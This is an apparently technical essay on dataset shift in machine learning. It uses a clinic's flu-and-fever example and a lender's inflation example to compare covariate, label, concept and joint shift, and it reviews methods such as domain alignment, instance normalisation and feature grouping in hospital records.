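Real changes are hard to date and to label, so researchers often test their methods on artificial ones. An easy way to make one is to permute the labels, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. This leaves the inputs unchanged, and researchers know exactly when the change occurs. Barboza and colleagues include such a swap in their data generator, CaDrift, under the name "severe shift".

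Swapping the labels greatly increases the error of a model that does not adapt, but the change is easy to detect and correct. In the clinic, a swap would raise the rule's error to 87%. A handful of labels would reveal this, and exchanging the rule's two answers would bring the error back to 13%, because fever would be as informative as before. After the second illness, no rule based on fever can have an error below 19%. The illness also affects only feverish patients, whereas a swap changes every patient's label. A method that recovers quickly from swapped labels may therefore do much worse when the change affects only some inputs or makes the inputs less informative.

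SEA and Sine, two common older generators, draw each input at random, independently of the previous one, and then change the rule that assigns the labels. CaDrift instead builds a causal network in which values depend partly on earlier values, and it can change any of the links. Changing one link can alter several features and the label together, which is closer to the mixed cases that Souza and colleagues expect in practice. But CaDrift still supplies each case with its label, so anyone studying late labels has to add the delay.

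## Whether the three kinds exclude one another and cover every change

The clinic's flu epidemic changed P(y) but left P(x|y) the same, so it is label shift. It also raised a feverish patient's chance of having flu from 80% to 93.6%. Because concept shift is any change in P(y|x), the epidemic is concept shift too.

| Change in the clinic | P(x) | P(y) | P(y\|x) | P(x\|y) | Names that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
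| **Extra feverish patients from the neighbouring practice** | changes | changes | same | changes | covariate shift |
| **Flu epidemic** | changes | changes | changes | same | label shift, concept shift |
| **Second illness, fever rate unchanged** | same | changes | changes | changes | concept shift |
| **Second illness, fever rate doubled** | changes | same | changes | changes | concept shift |

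Covariate shift and concept shift can't overlap, since P(y|x) stays the same in one and changes in the other. Together they cover every change between two distributions with the same support, because if P(y|x) is unchanged, P(x) must have changed. Label shift can overlap with either. It is usually a form of concept shift, but it can leave P(y|x) unchanged if the input determines the label. For example, a photograph usually determines whether the label is "cat" or "dog", so a rise in the share of cats is both label shift and covariate shift.

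Some definitions overlap even more. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, note that "concept shift" first meant a change in P(y|x) and later came to include changes in other conditional distributions. Kimura, Nakamura and Saito (2021), in *SHIFT15M*, for example, define concept drift as a change in either P(y|x) or P(x|y). Under this definition, every shift in the clinic, including the covariate shift, would count as concept drift, because the table can't change while both conditionals stay fixed. By Bayes' rule, P(x) / P(y) = P(x|y) / P(y|x), so fixing both conditionals fixes this ratio for all four combinations of fever and flu, and therefore the whole table.

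### Causal direction as the divider

Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid the overlap by asking which variable is the cause. Flu causes fever, so they describe the clinic by P(y) and P(x|y). The epidemic changed only P(y). The rise in P(flu|fever) follows from that change by Bayes' rule, so it doesn't count as a second kind of shift.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) make the main argument for dividing shifts this way in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They assume that the distribution of a cause is independent of the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. For instance, how many people catch flu depends on crowding and vaccination, while how often flu causes a fever depends on the virus and the body. We learn nothing about one from knowing the other, and if one changes, we have no reason to expect the other to change.

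When a model instead predicts a cause from its effect, such as flu from fever, P(fever) and P(flu|fever) both depend on the prevalence of flu, so both change when prevalence changes. P(y|x) should therefore stay the same under a change in P(x) if the model predicts an effect from its cause, but not if it predicts a cause from its effect. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes how this line of work began with the hope that causal mechanisms would make classifiers robust, and with the discovery that many classifiers in fact predicted causes from effects.

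The argument can also be tested with semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to a small set of labelled ones. If the inputs cause the label, P(x) contains no information about P(y|x), so the unlabelled inputs shouldn't help, but they may help if the label causes the inputs. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) cites a case where they provably do, in which a smooth curve maps each value of the cause to one value of the effect. Values of the effect bunch together where the curve is flat, so their density gives some information about the curve's shape.

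Schölkopf and colleagues checked the prediction against results already reported in three other studies. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that this meta-analysis supported the prediction and that later work on natural language found similar results. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns whether P(x) is informative about P(y|x) within one dataset, not whether causes and mechanisms change separately from one year to the next.

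P(y) and P(x|y) may change together for several reasons. A new strain of flu could spread faster and also cause fever less often, which would change both the cause, P(y), and the mechanism, P(x|y). The review of test accuracy mentioned earlier found that specificity sometimes fell as prevalence rose. Selection can also act on the effect. When the neighbouring practice sends over its feverish patients, both P(y) and P(x|y) change, although nothing about flu has changed.

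Schölkopf and colleagues also limit their analysis to one cause and one effect with no hidden common cause. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that if a hidden variable influences both inputs and label, a change in its distribution alters P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) even if every mechanism stays the same. They describe the usual taxonomy as "agnostic to causal structure" because different causes can produce the same change in P(y|x).

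Many problems don't have a single causal direction. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) considers inputs that include both causes and effects of the label. If the clinic recorded vaccination as well as fever, it would have a cause and an effect of flu. Suppose fewer patients are vaccinated this winter, but vaccination works as well as before and flu causes fever as often as before. Flu and fever both become more common, but the chance of flu given vaccination status and fever stays the same, so this is covariate shift. It would no longer be covariate shift if something other than flu also changed the fever rate.

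I think causal direction is still the best way to tell the kinds of shift apart, because it explains why the epidemic seems like one change and not two. But knowledge of the causal direction has to come from outside the data. Schölkopf and colleagues note that two variables alone provide no conditional independence that would reveal which is the cause. Methods that use other clues do only somewhat better than guessing on real pairs of variables.

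### The same fevers, two estimates

The choice of kind matters most when there are no new diagnoses. Suppose the clinic knows only that the share of patients with a fever has risen from 30% to 51.3%:

| | If this is covariate shift | If this is label shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevalence of flu** | 45.9% | 62% |
| **P(flu\|fever)** | 80% | 93.6% |
| **P(flu\|no fever)** | 10% | 28.75% |
| **Error of "predict flu if fever"** | 15.1% | 17.3% |
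| **Flu patients without a fever, per 1,000 patients** | 49 | 140 |

Both columns fit the unlabelled records perfectly. Counting more patients would make the 51.3% more precise, but would not show which column is right. A clinic that wrongly assumed covariate shift would estimate about a third of its actual number of flu patients without a fever.

Covariate shift and label shift can both be reasonable assumptions for the same problem. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) gives the example of a motor insurer that predicts claim sizes from the type of vehicle and the policyholder's age and region. The insurer would naturally assume that next year's policyholders will claim as much as similar policyholders did this year, which is covariate shift. It could also assume that claims of a given size will come from the same mix of policyholders as before, which is label shift.

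Even assuming label shift may not determine the new distribution of the label. Tasche constructs an example in which the label can be any number but the input has only two values. The share of the first value rises from 15.5% to 40%. Tasche ran a generalised version of the EM algorithm from three different starting points and got three clearly different label distributions, each of which reproduced the 40% almost exactly. All three also differed from the distribution under covariate shift. Because the input has only two values, the new data provide a single number, the share of the first value, which is too little to determine a whole distribution.

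### Automatic identification in medical imaging

Images contain far more information than a yes/no fever variable, which makes it possible to rule out some explanations. Under label shift, the new inputs must be a mixture of the old classes in new proportions. If a new scanner makes every image darker, no mixture of the old images will match the new ones, which rules out label shift.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) built a procedure on this idea in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. It first tests whether the new images differ from a reference set, using both the diagnostic model's outputs and the features from a second network trained without labels. If they differ, the procedure estimates the new prevalence as if label shift had occurred and resamples the reference images to match. If the difference in features then disappears,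 the procedure classifies the shift as a prevalence shift. If the difference persists, it classifies the shift as covariate shift, or as a mixed shift if adjusting prevalence has removed a difference in the model's outputs.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They simulated shifts by resampling the data to change, for example, the share of sick patients, women or images from a given scanner, and repeated each test 200 times.

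| Simulated shift | Size of new sample | Correctly identified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 images | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 images | 95% |
| Scanner or site | 500 images, or 250 mammography exams | 89% |
| Prevalence together with sex, scanner or site | 1,000 images | 85% |

Without the second network, the diagnostic model's outputs revealed fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women among the chest X-rays, presumably because the outputs of a model trained to find pneumonia depend little on a patient's sex.

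These are good results for a choice among three candidates, but the candidates don't include concept shift. If a second illness produced the same shadows on an X-ray as pneumonia, the procedure would have to report a different kind of shift or none. It also can't prove that a shift is label shift. Suppose referrals changed so that the new images had the distribution an epidemic would produce, while P(y|x) stayed the same. The procedure would report a prevalence shift, because it reports one whenever that explanation fits. Inputs alone can be enough to refute label shift if they are rich enough, but covariate shift is compatible with any new distribution of inputs within the old support.

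### Assumptions for joint shifts

The epidemic and the extra referrals could also happen in the same winter. Suppose flu prevalence doubles to 62%, and the neighbouring practice then sends over enough feverish patients to raise the clinic's fever rate from 51.3% to 70%. Prevalence then rises to 74.1%. The clinic would estimate a prevalence of 59% if it attributed all the extra fevers to referrals, and 89.2% if it attributed them all to the epidemic.

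Both factors have changed, whichever way one writes the joint distribution, so this is a case that Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to solve. Researchers have since proposed assumptions that let both factors change but keep something fixed.

Generalised label shift assumes that label shift holds after some transformation g of the inputs, so P(g(x)|y) stays the same even if P(x|y) changes. Suppose a model reads coloured digits, and both the colours and the frequencies of the digits change. If g discards the colour, the transformed inputs may satisfy label shift. The version in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (He, Yang and Wang, 2022) also requires g to keep all the information that the inputs contain about the label.

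*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) studies a kind of shift in which the joint distribution of the label and a few features can change in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features given the label and those few stays the same. If flu spread mainly among schoolchildren, for example, the joint distribution of flu and age would change, but children with flu might have fevers and coughs as often as before. Sparse joint shift reduces to label shift when the set of the few features is empty, and allows any change when it includes every feature.

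Factorizable joint shift, which He and colleagues introduced, concerns the importance weight for each combination of input and label. It requires the weight to be a product of two factors:

P_dep(x, y) / P_train(x, y) = U(x) V(y)

Covariate shift is the special case where V is constant, and label shift is the case where U is constant. In the clinic's combined winter, V is 2 for flu and 0.551 for no flu, as in the epidemic, and U is 1.36 for fever and 0.62 for no fever. The weight for feverish flu patients is the product of 2 and 1.36, about 2.7, so their share rises from 24% to 65.5%.

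A factorizable joint shift can make fever and flu more or less common, but it cannot change the strength of the association between them, as measured by the odds ratio. The odds of flu were originally 4 to 1 for feverish patients and 1 to 9 for the others, a ratio of 36. The epidemic and the referrals multiply rows and columns of the four-cell table by constants, which leaves the ratio at 36. The second illness, with the fever rate unchanged, lowers the ratio to 6, so this change is not a factorizable joint shift.

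Tasche proves that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse, and credits the observation to Dong and colleagues. In the proof, multiplying the training distribution by V(y) and rescaling it changes the label frequencies but not P(x|y). Multiplying the result by U(x) and rescaling again then changes the input frequencies but not the new P(y|x). Conversely, any sequence of covariate and label shifts is a factorizable joint shift, because products of such weights still factorize. The intermediate distribution need not have existed at any time, since in the clinic, for example, the epidemic and the referrals could have developed together.

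| Assumption | What stays fixed | What the weight depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(y\|x) | x |
| Label shift | P(x\|y) | y |
| Generalised label shift | P(g(x)\|y) | a factor for x times a factor for y, if g keeps all information about the label |
| Sparse joint shift | P(other features\|y, a few features) | y and the few features |
| Factorizable joint shift | Odds ratios between inputs and labels | a factor for x times a factor for y |

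The distinctions matter less when the input determines the label. He et al. prove that factorizable joint shift then implies generalised label shift. They argue that simpler assumptions are therefore fairly safe for recognising digits or objects, but questionable for tasks like estimating someone's age from a photograph.

However, a more general shift is harder to identify. Tasche's earlier paper, *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), shows that unlabelled deployment data do not fully determine a factorizable joint shift without further assumptions. If the clinic knows only that 70% of its patients have a fever and that the odds ratio is still 36, prevalence could be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Hao He and colleagues mention the trivial solution of covariate shift, in which V is 1 and U accounts for the whole change in the inputs.

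Their remedy limits the number of values U can take. They tested it on artificial data, where a model learns to predict health from wealth using a hospital sample with too many rich and too many unhealthy people. Their method had a loss of 0.626, compared with 0.765 for a model without correction and 0.600 for one trained on deployment data. Four methods based on narrower assumptions did no better than the uncorrected model. But the true U in this example has only two values, one for the rich and one for the poor, so the test mainly shows that the remedy works when its extra assumption is correct.

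Tasche suggests a different restriction, under which V must equal the ratio of new to old label frequencies. The EM algorithm finds the label shift that best matches the new inputs, and any remaining difference is attributed to covariate shift. In the clinic, label shift alone can reproduce a fever rate of 70%, so none of the change would be attributed to the referrals, and the estimate would be 89.2% instead of the correct 74.1%. With richer inputs, label shift could fail to account for the whole change, but the restriction would still need a justification from outside the data.

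### How much of each kind

Once labels arrive, one way to measure how much of a change belongs to each kind is to use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If equal numbers of old and new records are pooled, and T marks the period each came from, then I(X,Y;T) is the average information that a record's input X and label Y give about its period. It is zero if the two periods have the same joint distribution and one bit if the input and label always identify the period.

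By definition, it is the average of a logarithm over the pooled records:

I(X,Y;T) = E[ log P(x, y|t) / P(x, y) ]

Writing P(x, y|t) as P(x|t) P(y|x, t), and P(x, y) as P(x) P(y|x), splits the logarithm into two:

I(X,Y;T) = E[ log P(x|t) / P(x) ] + E[ log P(y|x, t) / P(y|x) ] = I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X)

The chain rule for mutual information gives I(X,Y;T) = I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X). The first term measures the change in the inputs, and the second measures the change in the relation between inputs and label. Covariate shift makes the second term zero, and strict concept shift in an X→Y problem makes the first term zero. The chain rule also gives I(X,Y;T) = I(Y;T) + I(X;T|Y), where label shift makes the second term zero.

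| Change in the clinic | Total, in bits | Inputs, I(X;T) | P(y\|x), I(Y;T\|X) | Labels, I(Y;T) | P(x\|y), I(X;T\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra feverish patients (60% with fever)** | 0.067 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| **Flu epidemic** | 0.071 | 48% | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| **Second illness, fever rate unchanged** | 0.037 | 0% | 100% | 37% | 63% |

The choice of factorisation changes how the total shift is divided but not its size. Under one factorisation the epidemic is entirely a change in the labels, and under the other it is a nearly equal mixture of a change in the inputs and a change in P(y|x). Choosing between them again requires causal knowledge. With only the unlabelled records, we can estimate just I(X;T), which is a lower bound on the total.

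A shift that is large when measured by information may hardly affect a model's accuracy, so another approach splits the increase in error instead. In the epidemic, the error of "predict flu if fever" rose from 13% to 17.3%. If we change the fever rate first and P(y|x) second, the error goes from 13% to 15.1% to 17.3%, and each change adds about two points. In the opposite order, it rises to 22.1% and then falls to 17.3%. The change in P(y|x) now adds 9.1 points, and the extra fevers remove 4.8, because after the epidemic the rule is more reliable for feverish patients than for the others. Neither order is the correct one, so anyone reporting "the share due to concept shift" needs to state the convention used.

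### Error bounds with two terms

Theorists have also tried to limit the deployment error by adding a covariate term and a concept term to the training error. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, start from a bound that Zhao and colleagues published in 2019:

R_dep(h) ≤ R_train(h) + d + min{ E_train|f_train(x) − f_dep(x)|, E_dep|f_train(x) − f_dep(x)| }

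Here f(x) can stand for the chance of flu given x. The covariate term, d, is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities that an input falls in any region where two available rules could disagree. The concept term is the smaller of two averages of the change in f, one over the old inputs and one over the new. For the epidemic, the bound is 13% + 21.3% + 16.1% = 50.4%. The true error is 17.3%, so the bound is correct, but it is of no practical use here because tossing a coin would have an error of 50%.

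Chen and Xia's main objection is that f_train has no definite value for inputs that never occurred in training, so the concept term is undefined when the supports differ. They use optimal transport, which pairs old inputs with new ones so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible (in their version, with a penalty that spreads the pairing out). Their covariate term S_cov is the cost of this pairing. Their concept term S_con is the average distance between the label distributions of the partners, which exists even if no input occurs in both periods. Their lemmas lead to a bound of the form

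R_dep(h) ≤ R_train(h) + L_h L′ S_cov + L S_con

where L_h limits how fast the model's output can change with its input, and L′ and L limit how fast the loss can change with the prediction and the label. It covers regression as well as classification, and one can estimate both shift terms from labelled samples of the two periods.

But S_con then no longer measures concept shift in the usual sense. When referrals raise the fever rate from 30% to 60%, the optimal pairing without the penalty matches 30% of all patients from no fever to fever. The chance of flu differs by 70 percentage points between those partners, so S_con is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, although P(y|x) hasn't changed. The two terms together can limit the error, but a positive S_con is not evidence that the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

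### How common changes in P(y|x) are

Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought joint shifts were rarer than the named kinds. Barrainkua and colleagues write that most real shifts are compound, and Butler and colleagues write that joint shifts are "more common than not in healthcare". None of them gives a count. Barrainkua and colleagues also use "compound" for a simultaneous change in the inputs and in a sensitive attribute such as sex, even if P(y|x) stays the same for each group. Their claim is therefore partly about what others would call covariate shift.

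*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using 86,000 model configurations, and divided the models' losses of accuracy between changes in P(x) and changes in P(y|x). Changes in P(y|x) were the most prevalent, which is a reason not to assume covariate shift by default.

The finding is less informative about causes, because a division into P(x) and P(y|x) has no separate category for label shift. That method would count the clinic's epidemic partly as a change in P(y|x), although a simple correction for prevalence would have fixed the model. Most of the comparisons were also between places, such as American states, so the balance may differ for changes over time.

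## Inputs that are measured or recorded differently over time

Data gathered over many years also change because people start to measure and record things differently. A hospital that buys new thermometers or a new record system changes its data even if its patients stay the same. In the examples so far, the clinic always recorded fever the same way, and only the probabilities changed.

Imagine a lender that uses applicants' incomes to predict who will default on a loan. Its inputs can change in three ways:

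| Change | Example | What the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| New probabilities on the same feature space | More people with low incomes apply | Weights, new class frequencies or new labels, depending on the kind of shift |
| A new map from the true quantity to the recorded value | Inflation doubles every recorded income | The map, to convert the new values |
| A new feature space | The lender stops asking about income and asks about rent | A way to relate rent to income, or a new model |

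### When prices double

A new map is a change of measurement, or domain shift in Storkey's terms. In Storkey's model, a quantity x0 that nobody observes determines the label y, but the data contain only

x = f_t(x0)

where the map f_t depends on the time t. The distribution of x0 and its relation to y stay the same. As an example of two such maps, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, mention photographing an object with an ordinary camera and with an infrared one.

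For the lender, x0 is an applicant's real income (what their money can buy), and x is the income stated on the application form. Suppose real incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 400, and applicants default exactly when x0 is below 100, so 25% of them default. At first x equals x0, so the rule "predict default if x is below 100" makes no mistakes.

Then prices and money incomes double, so x = 2·x0. Recorded incomes now run from 0 to 800, and applicants with recorded incomes below 200 default. The old rule flags only those with a real income below 50, so it misses half of the defaulters and its error rises from zero to 12.5%.

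Both P(x) and P(y|x) have changed. An applicant with a recorded income of 150 used to be safe and now defaults, so by the definitions used here this is concept shift. Importance weights don't help. They are 1/2 for recorded incomes below 400 and infinite above, because no old applicant recorded that much. The weighted old records would also give the old rule an estimated error of zero, since it was right about all of them. Dividing the new incomes by two restores both distributions and requires no new labels.

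### The same records from a different cause

The lender can only divide by two if it knows that prices have doubled. If prices had stayed the same and real incomes had doubled instead, recorded incomes would also be spread evenly between 0 and 800.

| | Prices double | Real incomes double |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded incomes** | spread evenly from 0 to 800 | spread evenly from 0 to 800 |
| **Default rate** | 25% | 12.5% |
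| **Who defaults** | people who record less than 200 | people who record less than 100 |
| **Error of the old rule** | 12.5% | 0% |
| **Error after dividing by two** | 0% | 12.5% |

The right-hand column shows an ordinary covariate shift, in which the repair harms the rule as much as inflation harms the unrepaired rule. Combinations of inflation and real income growth fit the records equally well. For example, if prices had risen by 40% and real incomes by 43%, the default rate would be 17.5%.

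Outside information could settle the question, but more applications would not. A consumer price index measures the map directly because it tracks the cost of the same basket of goods from year to year. In this simple example, even one outcome would distinguish the two columns, because an applicant with a recorded value of 150 defaults only if prices have doubled.

Without such information, the lender has to make assumptions. If the distribution of real incomes has stayed the same and the map is increasing, everyone keeps their rank, and the lender can recover the map by matching ranks:

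f(x) = F_dep⁻¹(F_train(x))

F_train(x) is the share of old applicants with incomes up to x, and F_dep⁻¹ gives the new income at that rank. The median income was 200 and is now 400, so f(200) = 400.

The map has to be increasing, because otherwise it could also reverse the scale. Suppose a new form records how far a person's income falls short of 400, so that x = 400 − x0. Recorded values are still spread evenly between 0 and 400, but the people who default now have values above 300. The old rule flags the richest quarter of applicants instead of the poorest, so its error is 50%. If everyone with an income below 200 had defaulted, reversing the scale would have reversed every label, and the old rule would be wrong about everybody. A monitor that uses only inputs would not detect the change in either case, because P(x) is unchanged.

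Actual incomes are skewed. Few people earn very much, so reversing the scale would move the long tail to the other end, and somebody might notice the change. But with several inputs, there are more ways to change the records without changing their distribution. For instance, two exam results with the same distribution could swap columns.

### Estimating the map

A common simplification is to allow only a change of location and scale, x = a·x0 + b. If the distribution of x0 has stayed the same, the means and standard deviations determine a and b up to the sign of a. In the lender's data, mean income has gone from 200 to 400 and the standard deviation from 115 to 231. Either a = 2 and b = 0, which is inflation, or a = −2 and b = 800, which is inflation with a reversed scale.

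Kun Zhang and colleagues proposed a more flexible version in 2013, in which each class has its own location and scale and the class frequencies can change too. As *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) states the condition, there is an invertible matrix W(y) and a vector b(y) for every label y, such that

W(y)x + b(y)

has the same distribution within class y in one population as x has in the other. Label shift is the special case in which W(y) changes nothing and b(y) is zero.

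According to *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020), a change in P(x|y) cannot in general be identified from old labelled data and new inputs, but it can be if it takes a restricted form such as this one. The lender's data show that the restriction is not enough by itself. The old defaulters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the other applicants from 100 to 400. For any default rate p, stretching the defaulters to cover 0 to 800p and the others to cover the rest reproduces the new incomes exactly. Two bell curves would have the same problem, because each can be stretched and moved to fit the other, so the classes could swap places. For the change to be identifiable, the distributions of the two classes must at least differ in shape.

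Later methods relax the model further. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues look for components of the inputs whose distribution within each class changes only in location and scale, and estimate the new class frequencies at the same time. The remaining components can change in other ways. In *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift*, Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to move the old data onto the new by optimal transport, which keeps the total movement as small as possible. They prove that under their assumptions the solution is unique and recovers the new class frequencies.

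In the income example, the transport with the smallest total squared distance keeps everyone's rank, so it is doubling rather than the mirror image. Assuming that ranks are preserved is a sensible default, but a form with a reversed scale would violate that assumption.

### Making old and new inputs look alike

Other methods train a network instead of estimating the map. The network learns to turn the inputs x into features g(x) that have the same distribution in both periods and still predict the old labels well. Shai Ben-David analysed this idea in his chapter of the 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, and the idea later became one of the main approaches to domain adaptation.

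A classifier can fail on new data even when alignment gives the old and new inputs exactly the same distribution. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one input variable. The old inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. The new inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. Adding 1 to the old inputs and subtracting 1 from the new ones spreads both evenly between 0 and 1. But each point in that range has opposite labels in the two periods, so any classifier's two error rates add up to 100%, and a classifier that is perfect on the old data is wrong about every new case.

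There was no conflict before the alignment, since the rule "predict 1 between −½ and 1½" is right in both periods. Reflecting the new inputs by replacing x with 2 − x would also have aligned them perfectly and kept every label right, but the unlabelled data give no reason to choose the reflection over the subtraction.

The same problem arises when a network could use either of two features. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes two features that both predict the old labels perfectly and whose distributions do not change between the two periods, although only one still predicts the new labels. Alignment provides no basis for preferring the reliable feature. It can help when the unreliable feature's distribution changes. If that feature had taken a single constant value in the new data, for example, alignment would have led the network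 to use the reliable one.

Changes in class frequencies cause a further problem. If g(x) has the same distribution in both periods, any classifier based on it predicts flu for the same share of patients, q, each time. Its error in each period is at least the difference between q and the prevalence. In the clinic's epidemic, prevalence rose from 31% to 62%, so the two errors add up to at least 31 percentage points, whatever q is. The unadapted rule "predict flu if fever" does slightly better, with errors that add up to 13 + 17.3 = 30.3 points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind.

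*Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) warns that under label shift, alignment can cause negative transfer, where the adapted model performs worse than the original. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) constructs a problem in which alignment does worse than random guessing, while a classifier trained normally on the old data also works on the new data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) compares domain adaptation to causal inference because the success of adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about things nobody can observe.

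A method that works can still be hard to tune without labels from the new data. Galstyan and colleagues studied a change of measurement that can depend on the label, as when a hospital scans its sickest patients on a particular machine. They trained a network to identify the digits 5, 6 and 9, with two colours for each digit, and penalised it for keeping information about colour beyond what the digit implied. When they chose the training settings and stopping point by accuracy on the old colours, the network correctly identified 100% of digits in those colours, 80% in new colours and 34% when the digits had exchanged colours. When they chose by accuracy on the new colours, it correctly identified about 96% in all three cases. Choosing that way requires labelled examples of the new measurement, which developers usually lack. *SKADA-Bench* (2024), a comparison of many adaptation methods, also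 found a clear gap between choosing models with and without labels from the new data.

### Normalising each series by its own history

In forecasting, the inputs and the output are usually in the same units, which makes some changes of measurement easy to remove. Reversible instance normalisation, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses only the stretch of past values from which the model forecasts. If m is the mean of those values and s their standard deviation, the model f receives

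x̃ = (x − m) / s

and the final forecast is s·f(x̃) + m. Suppose that every recorded value is multiplied by a positive number a and increased by b. The mean becomes am + b and the standard deviation as, so x̃ stays the same and the forecast is multiplied by a and increased by b as well. The method therefore handles inflation or a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit exactly, without an estimate of a or b.

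The original version also has a learned scale and offset, which it applies before the model and reverses afterwards. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, tested which parts of the method matter. They trained the same forecasting model on electricity use, solar power and road traffic, then tested it on later dates and on users or sensors that it had not seen in training. The table gives the mean squared error for forecasts of 24 values from the previous 168:

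| Normalisation | Electricity | Solar | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.16 | 2.74 | 14.44 |
| One mean and standard deviation for all training data | 23.55 | 2.35 | 6.51 |
| Reversible, with learned scale and offset | 0.93 | 1.31 | 7.30 |
| Reversible, without them | 0.93 | 1.31 | 7.30 |
| Reversible, without them, trained on normalised errors | 0.59 | 1.30 | 7.27 |

Reversible normalisation greatly reduced the error on the electricity data but increased it on the traffic data, where the series were already similar across sensors and dates. Berthelier and colleagues found that it made the training and test distributions of the traffic data less alike. The method's learned scale and offset made practically no difference.

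They also dispute the claim that the method solves distribution shift in general, since it doesn't address changes in how the future depends on the past. It can even create a problem by discarding the level of a series. Suppose a road can carry at most 100 cars a minute. The counts 10, 20, 30 and the counts 80, 90, 100 both become −1, 0, 1 after normalisation. A model that has learned to continue the trend predicts 40 in the first case, which may well be right, and 110 in the second, which is impossible.

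The lender would have the same difficulty if it normalised each year's incomes. That would remove the effect of inflation, but if real incomes had doubled, it would also remove the change that made people less likely to default. Berthelier and colleagues conclude that a robust method probably has to still depend somewhat on the original mean and standard deviation, but nobody has yet found a simple way to do this for every kind of model.

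### When the columns themselves change

If the lender replaces the question about income with one about rent, the importance weights for new records are undefined, because a weight compares an input's old and new probabilities and the old distribution assigns probabilities only to incomes. In the inflation example, the weight for an income of 500 was defined but infinite, because that income was possible and had never occurred before. The lender could make the weights well defined by putting both columns in one table and leaving missing values blank. But every new record would then have a blank income, which no old record had, so all the new records' weights would be infinite.

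*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia et al., 2025) calls a change in the set of columns a feature shift and distinguishes it from distribution shift, in which the columns stay the same. In a feature increment, the deployment data have all the old columns and some new ones. In a feature decrement, some of the old columns are missing. A change of record system can both remove old columns and add new ones.

Whether a change of measurement counts as distribution shift or as a new feature space depends partly on how the data are recorded. Cheng and colleagues count the replacement of a broken sensor as distribution shift, because the number of columns stays the same and only the precision changes. *Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (Hou, Zhang and Zhou, 2017) treats replaced sensors as a new feature space. Whoever maintains the database may decide whether the new readings go into the old column or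 a new one.

### A hospital changes its record system

In 2008 the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center switched their record system from CareVue to MetaVision, and the item number for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. The switch did not affect the heart rates themselves, but a model that used item 211 no longer received any.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much such changes hurt predictions on 21,877 intensive care stays. The public version of these records hides the real dates, so they got special permission to see the year of each stay. Their models used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care. They tested the models on each year from 2003, training them each time on all earlier years.

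They compared the 181 original items with 68 clinical concepts, into which they had grouped the items by hand. One concept contained both codes for heart rate, for example. The table reports AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Model | Average, original items | Average, grouped | Largest drop, original items | Largest drop, grouped |
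|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM network | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D network | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

For predicting whether a patient would stay longer than three days, grouping reduced the random forest's largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03.

Most of the loss in performance therefore came from the codes, not from changes in patients or treatment. Yearly retraining was a poor substitute for grouping. Most models did not recover quickly after the switch, and GRU-D, which is designed for missing values, began to recover only after about two years of new data. Statistically compressing the original items made performance worse. Automatically grouping them by their written descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models.

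The switch would have been easy to miss in an ordinary test, which mixes all the years together before dividing the data. In that kind of test, Nestor and colleagues' random forest scored 0.82 on the original items, compared with an average of 0.76 when predicting future years. With grouped items, the difference was only 0.017.

Grouping by hand takes clinical expertise, and another hospital's system would need a new list. It also assumes that the items in a group measure the same thing. One group combined glucose readings from finger pricks, serum and whole blood, which could hide a change in how often the hospital used each method.

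### Learning from a period of overlap

An organisation that plans a switch can run the old and new systems side by side for a while. Measuring the same case both ways at the same time removes the ambiguity in the inflation example. If a form records one income as 100 in old money and 200 in new money, the lender has evidence about the map from old values to new ones that does not depend on how the distribution of incomes has changed.

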